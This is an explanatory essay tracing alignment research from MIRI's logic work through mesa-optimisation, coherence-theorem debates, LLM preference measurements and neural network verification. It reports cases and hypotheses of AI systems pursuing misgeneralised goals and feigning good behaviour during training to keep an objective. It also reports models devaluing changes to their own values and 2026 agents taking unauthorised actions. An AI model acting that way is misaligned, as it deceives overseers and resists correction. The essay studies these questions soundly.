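In 2013 critics asked why MIRI had focused on logic rather than game theory or neural networks, for example. They argued that people, the most intelligent reasoners we know of, do not think in mathematical logic. Supporters replied that an AI would have to reason, that people who built a reasoner without understanding reasoning would not know what they had built, and that logic was the best available theory of reasoning.

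The critics reasonably replied that someone can make a window shade and know that it will block the light without knowing how the material does so. They also complained that the supporters' argument was too general. If logic is relevant to AI because it applies to all reasoning, it should be equally relevant to flying an airplane or having a happy marriage.

The window shade is a loose comparison, because its maker can test it in every kind of light it will meet, while a general-purpose AI will meet situations that nobody has tried. But this is a reason to have some theory, not to choose logic in particular. The contrast with game theory was also partly artificial, because the programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem are playing a game. One sympathetic researcher thought MIRI had found the right problems but doubted that formal logic was the best way to solve them. This researcher preferred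 complexity theory and statistical learning theory, which also apply to neural networks, and thought the important choice was between theoretical understanding and trial and error. This seems right, and it means the case for logic depends on its results rather than on its connection with reasoning.

### Machine learning as a field of approximations

Jacob Cannell raised a more fundamental objection when he commented at length on Soares's essay. He thought that MIRI had inherited the habit of looking for exact solutions from an older kind of computer science. He argued that modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, where a program draws realistic scenes using a few simple principles and a very large number of approximations for particular situations. People judge a new technique by trying it and looking at the results, rather than by proving that it is better than an old one.

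Cannell also thought that assuming unlimited computing power was misleading. For example, someone who imagines simulating an infinite universe on an infinitely powerful computer will think about how to calculate everything. A good practical program calculates only the parts that somebody looks at, so the size of the universe hardly matters. He suggested testing safety by experiment instead, starting with a population of childlike AIs and keeping the safest designs as they became more intelligent.

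Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions. Even AIXI, with all its computing power, can only guess what its environment is like, and he would gladly accept a statistical account of how a machine should model the world. He argued that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said that the world is uncertain, that exact solutions are impossible, and that they were stuck with complicated special rules. They would have been wrong, because Pearl and others then worked out the theory of Bayesian networks, which replaced a whole class of such rules. Soares believed that other equally important tools were still missing.

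Cannell disputed the history. As he remembered it, Bayesian networks quickly replaced expert systems only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-written rules remained dominant for decades in robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and most other important fields, until neural networks displaced them. If he was right, Pearl's work shows that better theory can replace special rules, but not that it usually does, and the largest change came from a method that needed less theory.

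Another commenter pointed out a weakness in his proposal to rely on experiments. An AI might behave well only until it had gained people's trust, in which case experiments on weaker versions would give no warning. Earlier in the exchange, Cannell had asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations. His question is a reasonable argument against demanding certainty, but it does not make the experiments more informative.

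Some participants wanted a theory of approximation, which would avoid the choice between exact proofs and pure experiment. They had in mind results of the type known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Suppose a learning program picks one rule from a list of N possible rules, and the rule it picks is right on all n training examples. If

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then with confidence 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. With a single rule and 95 per cent confidence, ln N is 0 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so this becomes the 3/n rule for clean test runs from the first section. The extra term ln N is the price of choosing the rule after seeing the examples.

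For rules that take 1,000 bits to write down, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 70,000 examples are enough to limit errors to 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the same formula gives a requirement of about 1.1 trillion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, so the formula is too pessimistic to explain their success. As another participant objected, the basic theory also covers only learning from labelled examples and ignores how learning unfolds over time. It would not cover an agent whose actions change what it encounters next. Extending the theory to such agents was an open problem, but its guarantees did apply to systems that learn from data.

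Soares ended his side of the exchange by imagining a future programmer who knows how to build a generally intelligent machine. He strongly expected that this programmer could explain the algorithm the machine uses to model the world and walk him through how it discovers general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say that nobody knew, because the machine was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. Cannell predicted that the machine would consist largely of neural networks, but that people would know in considerable detail what their circuits were doing. Another participant replied to Cannell that researchers understood the methods for training networks fairly well, but not the resulting networks, which are what matter for safety. This distinction applies to Soares's prediction as well.

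## Do rational agent models describe trained networks? 2016 to 2026

While MIRI studied ideal reasoners, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was becoming the dominant approach to AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined such networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Nobody writes down the goals of a trained network, so safety researchers now had to ask whether training would produce something with goals at all.

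MIRI responded in 2016 with a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. It assumed that advanced AI would come from methods like those already in use. Its eight topics included how a classifier could detect that several rules fit its training examples and prompt a person to say which one was meant, and how to make a system pursue a goal without taking that goal to extremes.

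### When training produces a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, asked when a trained network would itself pursue a goal. They called a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that give a low error, but the resulting network need not be one. They gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

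Suppose training rewards a network for getting out of mazes. The network might store a habit for each pattern of walls, or it might search through possible routes internally and choose the one that scores best on an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues called the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective can differ from the one that training rewards. If every exit in the training mazes is green, "reach the exit" and "reach something green" earn the same reward. In a maze with a white exit and a green wall, a network trying to reach something green would find an efficient route to the wall.

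They expected learned search to be more likely when tasks vary a lot. Storing a route of 50 turns for each of a million mazes takes 50 million entries, while one search procedure can solve them all. Learned search is less likely when the network can do little computation per answer, or when programmers have already supplied a search procedure.

Their most worrying case was a network that behaves well during training in order to keep its objective. They said this would require the network to care about what happens after later weight changes, to understand that training is selecting for a particular objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

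The paper was theoretical and did not demonstrate any of this in a trained network. Langosco and colleagues supplied part of the evidence in 2022. They trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. As in the maze example, it was competent at the wrong task. The experiment shows that training can instil the wrong aim, but it does not show that the network searches for ways to achieve that aim, because running right could be a simple habit.

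### MIRI gives up its own research programme

MIRI's leaders were meanwhile losing confidence that a theory would arrive in time. According to MIRI's history, trends in AI funding and progress led them to worry in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added a set of engineering-heavy projects, which Soares described in a 2018 update. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, with a foundation for machine learning that would be transparent from the start. So MIRI was still looking for an alternative to ordinary neural networks, though it did not propose a return to logic-based AI. It also decided to keep most new results private by default, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the work achieved.

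In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", as quoted in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI moved much of its work to public communication in 2023 and started a technical governance programme in 2024. According to a footnote in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt technical alignment with their present cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

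MIRI (2025) reported that its communications team had about seven full-time employees and that it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. Large donations then roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI now calls for a complete halt to AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem. It did not find a safer foundation, though one may exist, so safety researchers were left with the networks that companies were already building.

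### When did Yudkowsky change his mind?

The change in Yudkowsky's own view is harder to date. In 2008 he commented that he was "no fan of neurons". His name on the 2016 agenda shows that he took machine learning seriously as a possible route to advanced AI, but not that he thought it was the most likely one. Some accounts describe a Facebook discussion from around that time in which he still doubted that deep learning was the most direct route to general AI. These accounts rely on memory, and in January 2026 one person who had repeated the story said they had misremembered important details.

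In a 2023 TED talk he described modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers. He guessed that AI smarter than humanity would take at most two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. So by then he had come to expect far more of neural networks, probably after 2016. People who searched his writings for an explanation of when and why his view changed did not find one. His defenders concede that he misjudged how soon networks would succeed, and add that almost everyone else did too.

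Critics think the missing explanation matters, because his conclusions hardly changed when the technology did. They argue that today's networks learn from human writing and might pick up human values from it. A MIRI employee answered that the type of design was never central to the argument. On this view, any system capable enough to do what people hope for would be very hard to make safe, and a trained network is harder still because nobody designs its workings in detail. This defence needs a reason to think very different systems would behave alike once they were capable enough, which the rational agent model was supposed to supply.

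### The money pump

Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an advanced system able to improve itself would come to act like a maximiser of expected utility, because inconsistent preferences would lead it to waste resources by its own standards. It would then tend to preserve its utility function, protect itself and acquire resources, since these steps help with almost any goal.

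The standard illustration is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it holds A and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers.

1. It prefers C to A, so it pays $1 and swaps A for C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it pays $1 and swaps C for B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it pays $1 and swaps B for A.

The agent has A again and is $3 poorer. A trader can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

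An agent whose preferences contain no such cycles satisfies transitivity, one of four axioms that *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists as a basis for testing language models. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, if the utilities are 10, 4 and 0, that gamble offers a 40 per cent chance of A. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent satisfying all four axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, for some utility function.

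The theorem concerns agents that already satisfy the axioms. To predict anything about future AI from it, one must also assume that designers, competition or the system itself will remove the weaknesses that a money pump exploits. Training removes them only if they hurt the network's performance during training, so it does not correct cyclic preferences in a network that never meets a trader who exploits them.

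### Do coherence theorems imply goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) that the theorem permits far too much. It does not restrict what the utilities can depend on, and if they can depend on everything that happens, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the agent in the money pump holds A, C, B and A in turn while paying $3, and it maximises a function that assigns utility 1 to that history and 0 to every other. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches.

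Predicting that an AI will seize resources therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the AI cares about some simple feature of the world, like the amount of diamond. Shah thought people might well build goal-directed systems because they are useful, but that is an economic reason and does not follow from the theorem.

Katja Grace replied in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021) that a system that already cares somewhat about ordinary outcomes has a reason to remove its inconsistencies, because they make it lose some of what it cares about. That seems right, and it means the argument identifies a direction of change. It does not establish how strong the force is or whether a trained network starts with preferences about ordinary outcomes.

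*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputed a different step. People often cite theorems as proof that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse by its own standards. Thornley argued that these theorems do not prove this, and that an agent can violate completeness without choosing such a course of action.

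Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, but has no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−. Someone could leave the agent a dollar worse off by offering to swap its A for B, and then its B for A−. The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, even if the gap in its preferences remains. It gave up A, so it refuses A− and keeps B.

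John Wentworth and David Lorell answered in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent resembles a committee whose members each have a veto, and that the members could do better by making a deal. For example, two members might expect one offer that is equally likely to raise the first member's utility by 10 and lower the second's by 1, or to do the reverse. If each member vetoes its own losses, both gain nothing. If they agree in advance to accept the offer either way, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. After the deal, the committee acts as if it were maximising the sum of the members' utilities.

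The reply gives an agent a reason to close the gaps in its preferences when it can foresee such offers and bind itself to a deal, but it does not prove that all capable agents will close them. Thornley has also argued that gaps could be useful for safety, because an agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown would have no reason to spend resources on preventing either.

The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* originally counted Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments against him. Shah and another reader then suggested a more favourable interpretation, and a later note to the essay proposes adding caveats or dropping the example. The critics showed that one cannot derive a machine's goals from the axioms alone. Experiments were needed to find out how closely actual networks fit the rational agent model.

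### Measuring a language model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two outcomes, and the model was instructed to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

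They asked each question several times and in both orders. A model that always answered "A" would therefore choose each outcome half the time and appear to have no preference. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

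The researchers looked for preference cycles in randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In these models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

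In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which leaves a substantial minority of choices unexplained. This test comes closest of these to testing action, but the models only had to state a choice, not carry it out.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of N lives in each country. For example, if two countries' curves both have a = 1 and one lies 2.3 higher, one life there is worth ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The same model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

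Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the pill he would refuse. But Mazeika and colleagues stressed that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers are not random, but weaker evidence of values, because any fixed way of scoring sentences produces a ranking without cycles. For example, a program that always chose the longer description would make transitive choices, apart from ties, without valuing long descriptions.

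### Disputes about the measurements

The A-or-B format excludes the kind of gap that Thornley described, because a model without a preference must still choose an answer. The fitted formula then gives the two options nearly equal utilities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" and words each question in five ways. Researchers can then distinguish a model that ranks two values from one that ranks them only when instructed to.

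Another dispute is whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model ranks seven moral principles in one fixed order. The model judges which of two violations is worse, and a single ranking must predict its more frequent answer for all 21 pairs. If none of the 5,040 possible rankings does so, the hypothesis of a fixed order fails. An average score can hide this failure, because a ranking that is right for 20 of the 21 pairs is still about 95 per cent accurate.

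*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings fit a model's preferences better than one, using comparisons such as which of two jokes is funnier. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It then chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. These averages form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Such a model might pursue one aim throughout a conversation and a different one in the next.

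Utilities should also stay the same when the list of options changes. If a model chooses tea three times as often as coffee, adding water to the menu should leave that ratio at three to one. If the ratio shifts, the fitted utilities describe the model's response to one menu and may not predict its response to another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) turns this requirement into an index calculated from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers.

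Consistency might also be a by-product of how companies train language models. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a single score. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the usual formula for the scores imposes transitivity on the reward model. The survey recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

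For safety, the most important question is whether the measured preferences affect what a system does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test this link instead of assuming it, and its subtitle refers to a gap between utility and behaviour. It describes an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals of requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Such a gap makes stated preferences a poor basis for predicting that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. The preferences may still be real, since a person can prefer one charity to another without working harder when the first one benefits.

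### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the problem from the side of failure. If a capable system pursued the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time. If it had no stable goal, its failures should vary. They therefore put the same task to the same model at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

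error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. They defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

One of their versions scores an answer by its squared distance from the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and the model sometimes answers B and otherwise answers A.

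| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like its own survival. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in answers with more reasoning than the median than in answers with less, at similar accuracy.

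*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* explains this comparison differently. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain can lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Someone who only wants to forecast errors on long tasks can use the correlation under either explanation, but if the critique is right, the correlation reveals little about how the models work.

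The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest group of questions, the share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM observed that for another family, Gemma 3, the share fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He thought the paper's abstract was selective in emphasizing that larger models were more incoherent.

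One of the researchers replied that the relationship was positive in two of three settings. The first was a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, which is better evidence about people's impressions than about networks. In the second, networks of different sizes learned to imitate a hand-written optimiser that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues compared this to training a mesa-optimiser, and inferred that the networks learned the right objective faster than the ability to pursue it over many steps. RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not wrong goals. The networks also copied an optimiser that already had the right goal, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary training produces a wrong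 one.

#### What the measure leaves out

The model in the last row of the table makes the same mistake every time it fails, yet 90 per cent of its error counts as variance. In general, if a model gives one particular wrong answer in a fraction p of runs and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that carried out the same harmful plan in one run out of 100 would have an error-incoherence of 99 per cent, but would still carry out the plan about 100,000 times in ten million uses.

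Skilled behaviour can also vary on purpose. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the measure would count this as noise. RobertM asked why a tiny bias should reassure anyone if the variance, though larger, was also tiny. One of the researchers answered that any wrong goal would then at least differ between copies and over time, which would make it less dangerous. This is a sensible argument about goals that vary, but the measure cannot distinguish them from a single hidden goal that a system pursues only rarely.

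Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and revised their blog summary. One of them wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that variance can come from at least three mechanisms, each needing a different remedy.

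Averaging a model's answers can reduce the variance. In tests of o4-mini on science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. If the same held for the last row of the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to about 0.006 and error-incoherence from 90 to about 22 per cent. An agent cannot use this method to correct an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, after taking it.

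### What follows for more advanced systems

Engineers can use these findings to make modest forecasts. Large language models will probably answer further A-or-B questions in line with their earlier answers. On long and difficult tasks, repeated runs will probably fail in different ways, so a single test run is a poor guide to what can go wrong.

Forecasts about the goals of much more capable systems need assumptions that the experiments did not test. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers and thought the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They worried that where an objective is wrong, the part of the bias it causes would dominate as the other parts shrink. If variance contributes 0.16 to the error and a badly chosen objective contributes 0.01, variance makes up 94 per cent of the total. If better training then halves the variance four times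 without changing the objective, variance's share falls to 50 per cent. A trend measured on well-specified tasks could therefore reverse on badly specified ones.

AI companies also want agents that can finish long projects. Several commenters on RobertM's post argued that this requires steady pursuit of a goal, whatever today's networks do by default. Hägele and colleagues replied that companies train models to make fewer errors, which does not determine what kind of errors remain. Both points can be true, since an agent may pursue its assigned goal reliably and still have occasional failures that are unpredictable.

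In 2026 AI agents took a series of unauthorised actions, which MIRI's updates called "rogue AI incidents". These are evidence of persistent goal pursuit, but people dispute whether the agents had aims of their own or were pursuing assigned tasks too single-mindedly. The rational agent model fits both readings because it takes the goal as given, whatever its origin. Researchers also have to examine the network itself to tell whether it searches for plans or follows habits that happen to work, because behaviour alone does not settle this, as with the agent that ran past the coin.

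## What can be proved or read about a trained network, 2017 to 2026

Behaviour alone may not show how a network reaches its answers, but anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation and study every step. Since 2017 some researchers have used the weights to prove statements about all inputs in a given range. Others have tried to read what a network's parts represent, or relied on the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

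### Bounds for the two-sensor network

The simplest proofs track the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. For the two-sensor network, with both readings between 0 and 1, such a proof has three steps.

1. x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1.
2. The hidden units h1 and h2 replace negative values with zero, so both lie between 0 and 1.
3. The output y is the sum of h1 and h2, so it lies between 0 and 2.

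This is valid but loose, because y is the difference between the readings and never exceeds 1. Step 3 allows h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, which would require each sensor to read higher than the other. Splitting the proof into two cases rules this out. If the first sensor reads at least as high as the second, h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2. Otherwise, h1 is 0 and y equals x2 − x1. Both differences are at most 1, so y is at most 1.

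Straight lines can sometimes give the same bound without splitting. Let z be x1 − x2. For z between −1 and 1, h1 is never above the line (z + 1)/2, and h2 is never above (1 − z)/2. Adding the two lines cancels z and gives 1. But each line only approximates its unit. At z = 0, for example, the line for h1 gives 0.5, while h1 is 0. These gaps don't loosen the bound here, but in a large network they tend to build up from layer to layer until the bound is useless, and the program then has to split cases.

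The same method proves the whole handover specification. If the readings differ by at most 0.5, the corresponding lines add up to 0.5, so y is at most 0.5 and the controller keeps control. If the first reading exceeds the second by more than 0.5, h1 equals the difference and h2 is 0, so y exceeds 0.5 and the controller hands over. The same argument works with the sensors swapped. With the faulty weight of 0.9999, the calculation shows only that y is above 0.4999 in the second case, so the proof correctly fails.

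### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU is active when it passes on a positive sum and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a program has fixed the state of every unit, the calculation is linear and easy to check. But each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Checking that many at a trillion a second would take more than 10⁷⁰ years.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. One such puzzle is to decide whether 400 statements, such as "a or b", can all be true at once. A network can encode this puzzle. Let a and b be 1 if two claims are true and 0 if they are false. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − b) then outputs 0 if "a or b" is true and 1 if it is false.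 A network with one such unit for each statement can add up the outputs, and the total is 0 only if all 400 statements are true. (Further units have to reject inputs between 0 and 1.) A program that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind by checking whether the total can be 0.

Most practical problems are easier, because many units cannot change state within the range of inputs under study. If the first sensor reads between 0.8 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.2, h1 is always active and h2 is always inactive, so only one case remains. If only 20 of 300 units can change state, at most about a million cases remain.

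### From 300 units to 138 million weights

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, searches for a counterexample to the property and postpones splitting for as long as it can. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate unknowns and at first ignores the rule that connects them. A standard method for linear problems finds values that satisfy all the other constraints. Reluplex then looks for units where these values break the rule, adjusts the values one unit at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

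Suppose Reluplex searches for readings that make y equal to 1.1 in the sensor network. It might start with both readings at 0, h1 at 1.1 and h2 at 0. This breaks the rule for h1, which should be 0, and no choice of readings can fix the violation. Reluplex then splits on h1, and the linear method finds no solution in either case, so no counterexample exists.

Earlier specialised programs had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which formed an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and output advice on whether to turn. The researchers proved several properties, including that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if the intruder is close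 and on a collision course. For small networks and simple properties, such proofs removed the reason Nusser had reported in 2009 for distrusting neural networks.

An annual competition for verification programs, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the organisers ranked 13 programs in 2026. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

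The winning program, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its straight-line bounds to tighten the final bound, splits a case where that bound is still too loose, and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. In the main part of the competition it proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples, leaving about 6 per cent of the 3,373 problems unsettled. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

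| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
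| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for the largest network but left 77 unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simpler networks, and straight lines fit some of these operations badly. Some problems for the largest network also involve changes to only a single pixel, which affect few units. The designers had removed many of the easiest problems for the transformers and for the photos in 100 classes, so the proportions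 of problems settled do not apply to images in general.

When two networks compute exactly the same function, one can still be harder to verify than the other. The Relusplitter problems use networks rewritten so that more of their units can change state while every output stays the same. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of these problems, but PyRAT, another strong program, settled only 94.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photos into ten classes. One network, trained for changes to each pixel value of up to 2/255 of its full range, labelled 83.5 per cent of the original test photos correctly. A program could prove that the network would label 66.0 per cent of the photos correctly after any permitted change. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 reached only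 57.2 and 35.5 per cent on the same two measures.

#### Errors in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A program that reports a proof usually gives no evidence that others can check as easily, so a bug could make it approve an unsafe network. The organisers therefore included networks containing logic puzzles whose answers they knew, and others with counterexamples that are hard to find. On the second group, one of α,β-CROWN's 60 answers counted as incorrect.

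A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other entrant. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the problem set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, came within 3 per cent of the winner's score, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. Two people built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. People will want better grounds for trusting such a verifier than a good competition record. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Who or what wrote a verifier would then matter far less.

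Rounding is a further source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and their results can depend on the order in which they add them. The organisers fixed the software version used to test counterexamples, which makes results near a boundary repeatable, but they acknowledge that these results may still differ between machines.

### Why these proofs do not yet cover frontier models

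Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Faster verifiers and computers may narrow this gap, but the properties checked in the competition would also need to change.

Most of the image problems concern small changes to particular pictures. A proof about 200 images provides no guarantee for any other image. The definition of a small change is also less clear for text. Adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 words, so checking them individually is impossible.

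#### Specifying labels and specifying harm

The usual property for image classifiers is easy to specify. For an image x and a permitted change ε, the network must give the same label to x and to every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The specification covers only the network's inputs and outputs. It does not require the label to be correct, so a network that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can satisfy it.

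"Does no harm" cannot be specified as a rule about a network's inputs and outputs alone, because harm also depends on facts outside the network. The same answer to the same prompt about a dose of medicine may help one patient and injure another whose kidney disease is not in the prompt. The specification would also need a world model, covered in the next section, that describes the patient and what the drug does. Someone would then have to decide which effects count as harm, including in cases where a treatment with side effects is better than none.

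In practice, researchers replace harm with something they can define. The safeNLP problems in the table come from worries that chatbots give dangerous medical advice and that they don't admit to being machines when asked.

1. They took sentences of the kind that a filter should recognise and produced variants of each, with altered characters, words or phrasing but the same meaning.
2. A language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, of which the final problems use 30.
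3. They drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained all variants of a sentence.
4. The verifier had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label.

The proofs succeeded for 418 boxes, and the other 662 contained counterexamples. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and need not correspond to any real sentence, so the filter may work better than these results suggest. But a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the small filter, not the chatbot's answers or the language model that produced the numbers. The designers suggest using verified filters to screen what reaches a larger system, which could be useful but would not prove that the larger system is harmless.

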